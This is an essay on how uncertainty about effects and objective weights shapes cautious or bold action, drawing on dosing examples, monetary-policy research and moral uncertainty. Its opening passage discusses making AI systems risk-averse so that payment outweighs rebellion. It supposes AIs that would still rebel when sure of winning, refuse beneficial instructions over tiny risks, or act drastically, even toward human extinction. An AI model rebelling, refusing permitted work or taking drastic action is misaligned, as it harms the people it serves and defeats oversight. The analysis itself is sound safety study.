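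The prediction holds only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. An AI almost certain of victory would still rebel. One reader objected that the proposal might therefore remove the early, failed rebellions that would warn people of the danger. In reply, Forethought suggested that an AI paid to reveal its own misalignment would provide the same warning without the damage.

Too much curvature causes a different problem, because it makes the AI prefer a small, likely gain to a much larger but less likely one. An AI with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than earn $394 with a 51% chance of payment. With α at one millionth, the payment needed for cooperation rises from $394 to $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for very capable systems.

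A more basic objection is that an intelligent AI may reason its way out of such preferences, since giving up an even chance at the universe for a few hundred dollars looks foolish. Forethought answers that CARA agents still maximize expected utility, so nobody can exploit them through a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Repeating a bet doesn't give them a reason to change their preferences either. A bet that is unattractive to a CARA agent multiplies the expected value of e^(−αw) by a factor greater than 1. These factors multiply across independent bets, so a hundred such bets are even less attractive than one. These replies show that the preferences are consistent, but an AI could have consistent preferences over small sums without having learned to apply them to a chance of taking over the world.

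Current models provide only indirect evidence. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. They attribute the general trend toward risk neutrality to newer models using expected-value calculations more. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were more risk-averse, so the trend is not inevitable. But a bet this small provides little evidence about Forethought's proposal, because if a token were worth a dollar, an AI with α = 0.01 would value the gamble at $9.50, almost exactly as GPT-5.6 did.

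Larger hypothetical bets can separate the two. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave as if they had instructions describing a character with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Both Gemma models came close to matching copies that were given the instructions, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and rejected every favorable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on small bets carried over partly to astronomically large ones, but nobody can safely test a model on a real opportunity to take over.

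Even an AI that learned the curve perfectly would not always do less. The curve is almost flat for large gains but extremely steep for large losses. Forethought describes an AI with this curve that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. The AI would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If it cared about human welfare instead, it might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate.

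Forethought replies that payment would often keep such an AI obedient, because the AI could use the money to make a catastrophe less severe, which it values almost as much as preventing one. It concedes that payment may not be enough when an instruction multiplies a very small risk by 1,000 or more, and it advises companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare. Whether uncertainty leads an agent to do less therefore depends on how losses curve and on which error is worse, and an agent that considers inaction the worse error may act drastically instead.

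## Uncertainty about how the objective should be weighted

Uncertainty about an objective weight, such as how bad dizziness is compared with high blood pressure, affects the expected loss differently from uncertainty about θ. Uncertainty about the weight alone gives the agent no reason to be more conservative.

### Why only the average weight counts

Suppose an agent has two goals, with losses L₁ and L₂ that depend on its action and on θ. The total loss is w₁L₁ + w₂L₂. If the weights are independent of θ, the expected loss is

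E[w₁]·E[L₁] + E[w₂]·E[L₂]

Uncertainty about a weight does not change the best dose as long as the weight's mean stays the same, because the loss does not contain the square of any weight. Uncertainty about θ did lower the best dose, because the loss contains θ², whose average rises with the variance of θ. An agent that will learn nothing more before it acts should treat each weight as if it were certain to equal its mean.

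For example, suppose the doctor's loss is (10 − θa)² + λa², where a is the added dose, λ is the penalty weight, and θ has its usual mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5. For a known λ, the best dose is 10/(1.25 + λ). If λ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the best dose is 4.44 units. It would be the same if λ were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, or certain to be 1, because the mean is 1 in each case. The dose is well below 8 units (the best dose when λ is 0) because dizziness is harmful on average, not because the doctor is unsure how harmful it is.

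| What the doctor does | Dose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the mean of λ | 4.44 | 55.6 |
| Learns λ first | 8 if λ = 0, 3.08 if λ = 2 | 44.6 |
| Guards against the worst λ | 3.08 | 59.8 |

A doctor who can ask the patient about dizziness before choosing a dose will give 5.54 units on average, more than the 4.44 that is best without asking. The uncertainty is therefore a reason to find out more if possible, but not to give less in the meantime. Only a doctor who chooses for the worst case gives less because of the uncertainty itself. That doctor acts as if λ were certain to be 2, and would give 3.64 units if the only possible values of λ were 0.5 and 1.5.

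The mean of a weight can be far from its most likely value. If λ is 0 with 90% probability and 10 with 10% probability, its mean is again 1, and the best dose is 4.44 units. The doctor would give 8 units if they assumed that λ is 0, meaning that dizziness doesn't matter at all. An agent that acts on its single best guess about its objective can therefore be much too bold.

However, an agent may ignore a side effect if it does not know whether the effect is good or bad. If λ is equally likely to be −1 or 1, its mean is zero and the best dose is 8, the same as with no side effect. So the agent that Amodei and colleagues suggested would be careful because it assumes that random changes are bad on average, not because it is unsure of its reward function.

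### When the weight goes with the effect

The result changes if the weight is related to θ. Suppose patients who respond weakly to the drug also have stiffer arteries, so that the same remaining gap does them more harm. The loss is then w(10 − θa)², where *w* is larger for weak responders, and the best dose is

a = 10·E[wθ] / E[wθ²]

The doctor still believes that θ is 0.5 for half the patients and 1.5 for the other half. The table shows how the best dose depends on how much each group's loss counts.

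| Weight on weak responders : strong responders | Same as a probability of a weak response of | Best dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25% | 7.1 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 8 |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 10 |
| 5 : 1 | 83% | 11.4 |

The middle column is possible because the expected loss multiplies each state's probability by its weight. Tripling the weight on weak responders has the same effect on the decision as tripling their number. A doctor who counts weak responders' losses three times makes the same decision as one who counts everyone equally but expects three patients in four to respond weakly.

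Brainard's formula then applies to these altered probabilities. With a 75% chance of a weak response, the mean of θ is 0.75 and the certainty-equivalent dose is 13.3 units. The variance of 0.1875 reduces the dose by a quarter, to 10 units. The spread of θ still lowers the dose, but from a higher starting point, because the weights make the drug seem weaker than it is on average.

These doses match those for lopsided losses, where falling short was three times as bad as overshooting and the best dose was also 10 units. At any dose between 6.67 and 20 units, the weak responders fall short and the strong ones overshoot, so giving one group more weight also gives more weight to the error that group experiences.

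Attenuation disappears exactly when the weight is inversely proportional to θ. Setting w = 1/θ gives

(10 − θa)²/θ = 100/θ − 20a + θa²

The terms that contain *a* no longer contain the square of θ, so the best dose depends only on the mean of θ. It equals the certainty-equivalent dose however widely θ varies, provided θ is always positive. In the example, 1/θ is three times as large for weak responders as for strong ones, which is why a ratio of 3 to 1 gives 10 units. The best dose is below the certainty-equivalent one if the weight falls more slowly than 1/θ as θ rises, and above it if the weight falls faster. With w = 1/θ², for instance, a dosing error of a given size is equally bad for weak and strong responders, so the best dose is the simple average of the two ideal doses, 13.3 units.

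Levin and Williams (2003), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Central Bank’s Objective Function*, introduced such a link into Brainard's own model. They let the weight on the squared gap rise or fall in a straight line with θ. If γ (gamma) is the slope of that line and the mean weight is 1, the best action for a normally distributed θ is

a = y(μ + γσ²) / (μ² + (1 + 2γμ)σ²)

A γ of zero gives Brainard's result. A positive γ strengthens the attenuation, while a negative one weakens or reverses it. In the running example, the best dose is 7.1 units if γ is 1 and 10 units if γ is −1. Levin and Williams explain that attenuation protects a central bank against large rate changes that turn out to have unusually strong effects, and the bank needs less protection if misses matter little in those cases.

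### One unknown in both the effects and the weights

A link of this kind arises naturally when economists derive a central bank's loss function from household welfare instead of choosing the weights themselves. They usually do this in a New Keynesian model, in which firms change their prices only occasionally and the bank tries to limit the resulting harm. The same features of the economy then determine how strongly interest rates work and how much households lose when inflation or output fluctuates. A bank that is unsure of one of these features is therefore unsure of both the effect of its interest rates and the weights in its loss function.

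One such feature is how readily people postpone spending when interest rates rise. Soma (2017), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Deep Parameter Uncertainty*, keeps the weights fixed and finds that a central bank unsure how readily they do so should respond less to a shock, as Brainard's result suggests. Levin and Williams let the weights vary with this feature. If people postpone spending readily, interest rates have a strong effect on output, but households also mind fluctuations in output less, which weakens the case for a smaller response.

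In the same model, uncertainty about how long firms keep their prices unchanged has no effect on the best policy. Longer intervals make inflation respond less to demand, which weakens the bank's influence over it. They also make inflation more harmful, because prices that should be equal drift further apart. The weight on inflation is inversely proportional to how strongly inflation responds to demand, so the two effects cancel, as they did for the doctor when w was 1/θ. The cancellation depends on the bank minimizing its expected loss. Bounader and Traficante (2022), in *Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy in a Behavioral Environment*, study a bank that has no probabilities for the unknowns, in an economy where people are shortsighted. They find that policy becomes more aggressive when the bank is unsure how sticky prices are, but less aggressive when it is unsure only how shortsighted people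 are.

Levin and Williams also consider how easily buyers switch between competing goods, a number that affects only the weights. If only this number is uncertain, their formula for the best policy depends only on its mean, as it should when a weight is unrelated to the effects. If the number tends to be high when inflation responds weakly to demand, the best policy response becomes stronger.

Weights of this kind can depend on details that seem minor. If the time between a firm's price changes is random, some prices stay out of date for very long periods, and the weight on inflation is about 100 times the weight on the output gap, which is the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if all prices adjusted at once. Levin and Williams report that the two weights are roughly equal if every firm changes its prices after a fixed time.

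#### When uncertainty raises the average weight

*Optimal Monetary Policy in a Micro-founded Model with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kimura and Kurozumi, 2003) gives a different reason for a stronger response. In its model, some firms set their prices by careful calculation, while others follow a rule of thumb based on past prices. The bank doesn't know how many firms do each. Estimates from different countries and methods range from almost no dependence of inflation on its past to almost complete dependence.

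The share of rule-of-thumb firms also determines the loss function's weight on changes in inflation from one period to the next. This weight is proportional to the ratio of rule-of-thumb firms to calculating firms. If half of the firms calculate, the ratio is 1. If the share that calculates is equally likely to be a quarter or three quarters, the ratio is equally likely to be 3 or one third, so its average is 1.67. The average share is still one half, but the uncertainty has raised the expected weight by two thirds. Only the mean of the weight still matters, but here that mean depends on how uncertain the bank is about the share.

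The bank's objective also penalizes large movements in interest rates, and the weight on those stays fixed. A higher weight on stable inflation therefore makes the bank more willing to move rates. Kimura and Kurozumi calculated the bank's first response to a shock when the average share of calculating firms was 25%, 50% or 75%. Uncertainty made the response stronger in every case. They then repeated the calculation with the weight held at the value it would have if the share were known. Uncertainty still strengthened the response, but by less, so the uncertain weight accounted for only part of the increase. The rest came from uncertainty about how long inflation persists.

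In their model, the best policy can depend heavily on the bank's exact beliefs. If the bank considers every share between 0 and 100% equally likely, the expected weight is infinite, because the weight grows without limit as the share of calculating firms approaches zero. The bank should then try to stabilize inflation and output completely, however much interest rates must move. The direction of the result also depends on which weight is uncertain. If uncertainty about the share had raised the expected weight on interest-rate movements instead, the bank would have done less for the same reason.

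Kimura and Kurozumi repeated the exercise for consumers, some of whom spend what the average household spent in the previous period. These consumers react neither to interest rates nor to the shocks that change other people's wish to spend. The more of these consumers there are, the weaker the effects of both the bank's policy and the shocks, so the two strengths are positively correlated. This is the kind of correlation between effect and disturbance that can make the best dose exceed 10. Like the uncertain weight and the uncertain persistence of output, it makes the bank's response stronger.

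These results assume that the bank can commit to a future course of policy. *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Parameter Uncertainty in a Simple Microfounded Model* (Kurozumi, 2010) studies a bank that cannot commit and decides afresh each period. Uncertainty still makes the best policy more aggressive under certain conditions, which depend on how long shocks last and how strongly policy works. Kurozumi reports that deriving these conditions requires accounting for the uncertainty about the welfare weights and about how shocks spread.

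#### An estimated model of the US economy

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2008), in *Welfare-Maximizing Monetary Policy under Parameter Uncertainty*, measured how uncertain such weights might be in practice. They fitted a small model to US data from 1966 to 2006 and drew 1,000 sets of parameters from the range consistent with the data. With the weight on price inflation scaled to 1 at their best estimates, it fell between nearly 0 and 159 in 70% of the draws. The median was 0.92, but the mean was 132.

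They then searched for the best interest-rate rules. For a rule that responds only to inflation and the output gap, uncertainty cut the response to the gap from 27.9 to 7.0 and raised the response to inflation from 0.01 to 15.4. The reason was that the bank measures the output gap badly, not that the weights are uncertain. A bank that doesn't know the parameters also misjudges how much the economy can produce, so it should rely less on the gap.

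A more general rule, which also responds to wages and to an estimate of the natural interest rate, became more aggressive throughout. Its response to price inflation rose from 391 to 481 and its response to wage inflation from 694 to 781. Edge and colleagues contrast this increase with Brainard's result, but the increase depends on their model of price and wage setting. They also tried another standard model that describes the economy's behavior in approximately the same way but gives wage inflation much more weight. In that model, uncertainty lowered the general rule's response to wage inflation from 324 to 256 and its response to the output gap from 8.7 to 5.6, while its response to price inflation rose from 16 to 23. Because the two models imply nearly the same behavior, data on the economy can do little to show which weights are right.

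The practical stakes in this model are also small. Under the best policy, the welfare loss is less than 0.01% of consumption, and the general rule chosen ignoring uncertainty does almost as well on average as the one designed to account for it.

### Choosing a unit

The mean weight of 132 partly reflects the units in which the model measures welfare. The parameters that describe household preferences also set the scale of those units, so they raise or lower all the weights together, and the ratios between the weights hardly vary. Under the best policy for each set of parameters, the average loss is almost 20 million welfare units, compared with 718 at the best estimates. As a share of consumption, the average loss is 0.007%, compared with 0.006%. A bank that minimizes the average loss in welfare units in effect treats the parameter sets with the largest scale as far more probable than they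 are. If it converted each loss into consumption before averaging, the parameter sets would count much more equally.

Any agent that is uncertain about its weights faces the same choice of scale. Suppose the doctor thinks closing the gap is equally likely to be four times as important as avoiding dizziness or a quarter as important. Let θ be 1 for certain, so that only the weights are uncertain. The doctor would give 8 units if sure of the first weighting and 2 units if sure of the second.

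If the weight on dizziness is fixed at 1, the weight on the gap is either 4 or 0.25, with a mean of 2.125, and the best dose is 6.8 units. If the weight on the gap is fixed at 1 instead, the weight on dizziness has a mean of 2.125, and the best dose is 3.2 units. Whichever goal doesn't have the fixed weight gets more than twice as much weight on average. If the two weights always add up to the same total, the best dose is 5 units. The doctor's beliefs about the ratio of the weights are the same in all three cases.

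The doses differ because each unit makes one possibility count for more. Compared with fixing the total weight, using dizziness as the unit multiplies the whole loss by four in the case where the gap matters more. This has the same effect as raising the probability of that case from 50% to 80%. The choice also affects the earlier example, where λ was 0 or 2. The best dose there is 4.44 units if closing the gap is worth the same in both cases, but 5.7 if the weights must add up to the same total.

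Sometimes the facts determine which unit to use. If the doctor knows how much harm high blood pressure does and is unsure only how much this patient suffers from dizziness, the harm from high blood pressure is the right unit. Choosing a unit is a serious problem when nothing has the same value across the possibilities.

### Proposals from moral uncertainty

Philosophers have debated this problem in work on moral uncertainty, or how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory may rank the options and even measure their value, but on its own scale. The standard approach is to choose the option with the highest expected value across theories, which requires a common scale. If the theories agree on something, such as how bad a headache is, that can provide the common unit.

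Under this approach, an unlikely possibility with enormous stakes can determine the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that dizziness matters 1,000 times as much as the gap, and otherwise it doesn't matter at all. With the gap as the unit, the mean penalty weight is 10 and the best dose is 0.91 units. If the two weights must instead add up to the same total in both cases, the best dose is 9.9 units, so the doctor's caution here comes almost entirely from the choice of unit.

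Several proposals don't require a shared judgment. The table shows the best dose under each proposal for the doctor who thinks the gap is either four times or a quarter as important as dizziness, both when the available doses run from 0 to 10 units and when they run from 0 to 20.

| Proposal | Doses from 0 to 10 | Doses from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 5 | 6.2 |
| Equal variance | 5 | 6.3 |
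| Most probable view only (51% that the gap matters more) | 8 | 8 |
| Bargaining, with no added dose if there is no agreement | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Bargaining, with a coin toss if there is no agreement | 5 | 5 |

Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) proposed scaling each theory so that the distance between its best and worst available options is the same. This prevents a theory from dominating just because its numbers are large, but it makes the choice depend on options that nobody would take. For example, a dose of 20 units is bad if the gap matters more and terrible if dizziness does. Adding that dose to the options therefore compresses the scale of the view that dizziness matters more, and the chosen dose rises from 5 to 6.2 units. An agent using this method can become less cautious because a disastrous option has become available.

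In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord prefer to equalize the variance of each theory's values across the options when the theories provide no common scale. The variance depends on every option, not only the two extremes, but in this example the dose rises by slightly more, to 6.3 units. One remedy is to set the scales once, over a broad collection of options, and use them for every decision. The agent's caution then doesn't change with the list of options, but someone has to decide what belongs in the collection.

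Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), argue for acting on the theory one finds most probable. This requires no common scale for comparing theories, but it ignores the size of the stakes. A doctor who is 51% sure that the gap matters more gives 8 units, and one who is 51% sure that dizziness matters more gives 2. A small probability that an action is catastrophic has no influence, so this method makes an agent cautious only if the cautious view is the most probable one.

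In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2019), Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examine treating moral theories as parties to a negotiation. In the standard solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what would happen without an agreement. Changing the unit of one party's gains multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice.

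Bargaining removes the need for a common unit, but how cautious it makes the agent depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the doctor would then leave the dose unchanged, both parties must prefer the chosen dose to no added dose. On the view that dizziness matters more, any added dose above 4 units is worse than none, so the bargain can't exceed 4 units, and it settles at 2.6. If a coin toss would instead decide between 8 and 2 units, the bargain is 5.

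## Choosing for the worst case

The doctor needs a probability for each possible value of θ to work out an expected loss. With a new drug, the doctor may know only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The doctor can still use minimax, which means choosing the dose whose worst possible loss is smallest. Here that dose is 10 units, the same as under certainty, so minimax is less cautious than Brainard's rule even though it is based only on worst cases. The dose drops to zero if the doctor can't rule out that the drug raises blood pressure instead of lowering it.

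### Why an agent might refuse to assign probabilities

An agent may have too little past data to judge how likely an event is, especially if it has never happened. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) gives this as the usual reason for not assigning probabilities. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) adds that a central bank's model, if realistic, contains so many uncertain numbers that stating a belief about each one is impractical, and that the model may fail in ways the bank cannot yet describe.

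Treating all possibilities as equally likely does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how the agent describes them. If every θ between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely, the dose with the lowest expected loss is 9.2 units. The doctor could instead describe the same patients by the dose each one needs, which ranges from 6.7 to 20 units. If every dose in that range is equally likely, the best choice is 11 units. Both ways of expressing ignorance are equally natural, but they put the best dose on opposite sides of 10 units.

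Minimax requires only a list of what could happen. Barlevy illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker in a dense forest knows that a straight road passes one mile away, but not in which direction. A hiker who walks one mile out and then follows a circle around the starting point is certain to reach the road within 7.28 miles. In 1957, John Isbell found a route that guarantees reaching it within 6.40 miles, and no other route has a lower maximum. The hiker can work this out without knowing where the road is likely to be.

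The economist Christopher Sims objected that agents should adopt subjective probabilities anyway, because minimax can violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer an action no matter which event it knew to be true, it should also prefer that action when it doesn't know which is true. Barlevy replies that many people knowingly make choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. In experiments based on a proposal by Daniel Ellsberg, people often prefer a lottery with known odds to one with the same prizes and unknown odds. This shows that people dislike unknown odds, but not that they should guard only against the worst case. Barlevy concludes that the choice of criterion is a matter of taste.

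### A known sign and an unknown size

For any dose, the worst case is at one end of the range of θ, because the squared gap grows as θ moves away from the value that would close the gap exactly. The doctor therefore needs to compare only the weakest and strongest responses.

| Dose | Loss if θ = 0.5 | Loss if θ = 1.5 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
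| 12 | 16 | 64 | 64 |

The larger of the two losses is smallest at 10 units, where they are equal. Cutting the dose from 10 to 9 would lower the strong responder's loss by 12.75 and raise the weak responder's by 5.25. With equal odds, this cut lowers the expected loss, which is why the earlier dose was lower, at 8 units. A minimax doctor stays at 10 because the cut would raise the larger loss.

Barlevy solves this problem for any range. If the lowest possible value of θ is *l*, the highest is *u*, and both are positive, the minimax action is

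a = y / ((l + u)/2)

The dose depends only on the midpoint of the range. If θ could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9, the worst loss would rise from 25 to 81, but the dose would still be 10. A range of 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the dose to 6.7 units, and a range of 0.2 to 1.2 raises it to 14.3. Barlevy expects ranges estimated from past data to be roughly symmetric around the best estimate, unless the noise in the data is skewed. When the range is symmetric, an agent that knows the sign of its effect should act as if its best estimate of the size were exact.

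### An unknown sign

Now suppose θ could be anywhere between −0.2 and 2.2. The midpoint is still 1, but the drug might raise blood pressure. Leaving the dose alone gives a loss of 100 whatever θ is. Any increase in the dose would make the loss higher than that if θ were −0.2, and any reduction would do the same if θ were 2.2. The minimax action is therefore zero.

Barlevy also explains this by imagining an opponent who picks θ after seeing the dose. If θ can be zero, the opponent can always cancel the drug's effect, so no dose can improve on the worst case of doing nothing. If θ can also be negative or positive, the opponent can make any change in dose harmful.

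Barlevy presents this as a more extreme, worst-case version of Brainard's result. But the attenuation comes from assuming that the effect could have either sign, or that its range extends further upward than downward, and a wide range alone does not produce it. The minimax dose can also change abruptly, whereas Brainard's falls gradually as the variance of θ rises. If θ lies between 0.01 and 1.99, the minimax dose is 10 units, with a worst loss of 98. If the range is −0.01 to 2.01, the dose is zero and the worst loss is 100. Giving 10 units in that second case would raise the worst loss only to 102, and would close the whole gap if θ were 1. Barlevy sees this as a weakness of minimax, because a tiny improvement in the worst case can justify a much larger loss in most others.

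The statistician Leonard Savage considered minimax too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret instead. Regret is the agent's loss minus the smallest loss it could have achieved if it had known θ. Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table shows what this changes if θ lies between −0.2 and 2.2 and the doctor can raise the dose by at most 20 units but cannot lower it.

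| Rule | Dose | Worst loss | Largest regret | Loss if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lowest expected loss, every θ equally likely | 6.8 | 129 | 49 | 11 |
| Minimax regret | 7.6 | 133 | 45 | 6 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 10 | 144 | 144 | 0 |

If θ is −0.2, a dose of 7.6 units gives a loss of 133. The doctor could not have avoided 100 of this, so the regret is only 33. If θ is 0.5 and the doctor does nothing, the regret is 100, because 20 units would have closed the gap. Minimax regret counts missed opportunities as well as harm, so it is much less favorable to inaction.

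This result depends on the limits on the dose. If the doctor could raise or lower the dose without limit, a large enough change would close the gap for any θ except zero, and doing nothing would then be the minimax-regret choice as well.

### Why robust policies are often bolder

Economists call a policy robust if it performs well in the worst case. In their early work on robust monetary policy, they mostly found that a central bank should respond more strongly when it is uncertain. Barlevy names Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2001), Giannoni (2002), and Onatski and Stock among the studies with this finding. This result seems to contradict both Brainard and the zero dose, but these studies assume different kinds of uncertainty and more than one objective.

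A known side effect is enough to produce a stronger response. Suppose again that the drug causes dizziness, so the loss is (10 − θa)² + wa², and that the doctor knows *w*.

| Weight on dizziness, w | Best dose if θ = 1 | Minimax dose if θ is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |

A doctor who guards against the possibility that a drug is weak gives a larger dose if the dizziness it causes is mild, because undertreatment is then the greater danger. If the dizziness is serious, the doctor gives a smaller dose, because a weak drug doesn't help enough to justify the side effect. So when an action has a downside of its own, knowing the sign of its intended effect is not enough to determine whether guarding against the worst case means doing more or less.

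#### Different kinds of model error

The central bank in Onatski and Stock's paper faces a danger like that of the weak drug. They model the US economy with one equation for inflation and one for the output gap. The bank sets the interest rate as one number times inflation plus another times the output gap. The economist John Taylor had suggested 1.5 and 0.5. Onatski and Stock calculated the best numbers if the model is exact, and then the best numbers if the bank fears various errors in it.

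| What the bank fears | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary shocks (the model is exact) | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| The worst mix of shocks and model errors, with squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| The same, if only the largest miss counts | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Errors anywhere in the model that can change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| The same, but only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

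For the last two rows, the smallest worst-case loss was too hard to compute, so Onatski and Stock instead looked for the rule that keeps the economy stable under the largest errors.

They attribute the stronger responses to a central bank's worst case, in which inflation would spiral out of control and interest rates have almost no effect on it. Only a forceful rule can help then, though it makes the economy more volatile if the model was right. Adding moderate measurement error to the data lowered the strongest response to inflation only from about 6.4 to between 5.8 and 6.2.

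The result weakens as the bank specifies more precisely how its model could be wrong. If the model's errors stay constant over time, the robust policy responds to the output gap about as strongly as it would without model uncertainty, and its response to inflation falls toward 1, the lowest value at which even the original model is stable.

Onatski and Stock also proved a result for a simplified model in which the bank is unsure only how strongly output affects inflation. However the bank weighs inflation against output, the rule that is optimal under certainty already tolerates as large an error as any rule can, so the bank does not need to respond more strongly. The limit is an error as large as the effect itself, at which point output might have no influence on inflation. So here too, the result depends on whether the bank can be sure that its actions work in the expected direction.

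#### An uncertain trade-off

In Giannoni's study, the bank is unsure about the numbers that determine how it can trade off its goals. Barlevy explains the result with a simplified version. Suppose a shock raises inflation by 10 points, the bank can reduce inflation by one point for every *s* that it is willing to divide into a point of output, so that removing *c* points of inflation lowers output by c/s. If inflation and output count equally, the loss is

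(10 − c)² + (c/s)²

If *s* is certain to be 1, the bank should remove 5 points of inflation. If *s* could be as low as 0.5, then 0.5 is always the worst case, because removing each point of inflation then reduces output the most. The bank should plan for that case and remove only 2 points.

Barlevy calls this policy more aggressive because the bank protects output more firmly from the shock. But the bank also does less about inflation, so someone who measures the size of the action by how much inflation it removes would call the same policy conservative.

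### Acting on a noisy estimate

The agents in these examples know a range of possible effects but have no new evidence about where in the range the truth lies. In practice, a central bank or a doctor usually has an estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues study how to use one. Their agent has *k* instruments and *m* targets, and must estimate the effect of every instrument on every target. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution whose spread and correlations the agent knows. With one instrument, the loss is

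ω₁(y₁ − θ₁a)² + … + ωₘ(yₘ − θₘa)²

where the gaps yᵢ and the objective weights ωᵢ are known. The targets can be different outcomes or the same outcome at different times.

An agent in this position chooses a rule that assigns an action to every estimate it might receive. The rule's expected loss, averaged over the errors in the estimate, depends on the true effects. The minimax rule minimizes the largest expected loss that any possible set of true effects could produce. The agent assigns probabilities to the errors in its evidence but not to the true effects.

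Montiel Olea and colleagues compare three rules. The plug-in rule treats the estimate as exact, the do-nothing rule ignores it, and the cautious rule uses Brainard's formula, with the estimate as the mean and the variance of its error as the variance. The table shows the results of applying the plug-in and cautious rules to the doctor's gap of 10, if the estimate of θ has a standard error of 0.5.

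| Estimate of θ | Plug-in dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.8 |
| −0.1 | −100 | −3.8 |

#### One target

The plug-in rule performs badly when the estimate is close to zero. If the true θ is 0.5 but the estimate is 0.1, the rule's dose of 100 units would lower blood pressure by 50 points and give a loss of 1,600, while the cautious dose of 3.8 units would give a loss of 65.

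Estimates that land near zero by chance make the plug-in rule's expected loss infinite. An estimate ten times closer to zero is about ten times rarer, but it leads to a dose ten times larger and a loss about a hundred times larger. Rarer estimates therefore add more and more to the average loss as they get closer to zero. This happens for every true effect except zero, however precise the estimate is.

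The plug-in rule fails often, which its infinite average alone does not show, because events too rare to matter could also make an average infinite. The rule does worse than doing nothing if the estimate has the wrong sign, or if it is less than half the true effect, because the doctor then overshoots by more than the original gap. When the true effect is as large as the standard error, this happens 30.9% of the time, and about half of these cases are wrong-sign cases. The cautious rule does worse than doing nothing only when the sign is wrong, which happens 15.9% of the time, because its doses are too small to overshoot that far.

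With one target and one instrument, the cautious rule's expected loss is never higher than that of doing nothing, and is lower unless θ is zero. This is because an estimate that is right on average has the correct sign more often than not, and the cautious rule responds only weakly when the estimate is close to zero. A doctor who is unsure of the sign of the drug's effect should therefore use the estimate, even when guarding against the worst case, whereas the doctor in Barlevy's version had no such evidence to use.

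#### Several targets

Suppose the drug also affects heart rate, which is 10 beats above its target and counts equally. Doing nothing now gives a loss of 200. If each unit of the drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point but raises heart rate by 1 beat, the loss is

(10 − a)² + (10 + a)² = 200 + 2a²

In this case, any change in dose makes things worse, so a rule that ever acts on its estimate has an expected loss above 200. Doing nothing always gives a loss of exactly 200, so it is the only minimax rule, however good the estimates are.

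The doctor could avoid this conclusion only by ruling out in advance every case in which the drug's benefits for one target exactly cancel its harm to the other. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that this takes quite detailed knowledge of the effects. Ruling out very large harms would not help, because the conclusion holds if even one such case remains possible.

With several targets and several instruments, doing nothing is also the only minimax-regret rule. Suppose each unit of drug A lowers blood pressure by 1 point and raises heart rate by 1 beat, while each unit of drug B lowers blood pressure by 1.01 points and raises heart rate by 0.99 beats. Adding 1,000 units of B and removing 1,000 units of A would close both gaps exactly, so a doctor who did nothing would have a regret of 200. But if B instead lowered blood pressure by 0.99 points and raised heart rate by 1.01 beats, the same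 change would double both gaps and cause a loss of 800. A doctor could not realistically estimate the effects precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, so no rule can guarantee a regret below 200. The argument depends on doses that no doctor could give, as did the argument for a zero dose under minimax regret in the single-target case.

#### Why the cautious rule is still better

Montiel Olea and colleagues do not recommend doing nothing, because they think avoiding a small loss in a few cases does not justify ignoring good evidence in every case. If the drug lowers both blood pressure and heart rate by about 1 per unit, and the doctor has estimated this precisely, a dose of about 10 units would remove almost all of the loss of 200.

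The cautious rule gains most of this benefit, and its worst case is only slightly worse than the minimax value. With one instrument, its expected loss is at most 10.4% above that of doing nothing, or about 221 instead of 200 in the two-target example. The 10.4% figure comes from a numerical search with a million starting points and applies to normally distributed errors. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved only a looser bound of 16.9%. If the errors in the estimates are independent and equally large, the excess is 8.7% with two targets and shrinks toward zero as the number of targets grows.

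The guarantee is weaker with more instruments. With two, the proven limit on the loss is 86.6% above the loss from doing nothing. More dampening doesn't always help either. Montiel Olea and colleagues cite a 1983 result by the statistician Mark Berliner that the plug-in rule beats the cautious rule when there is one target and five or more instruments.

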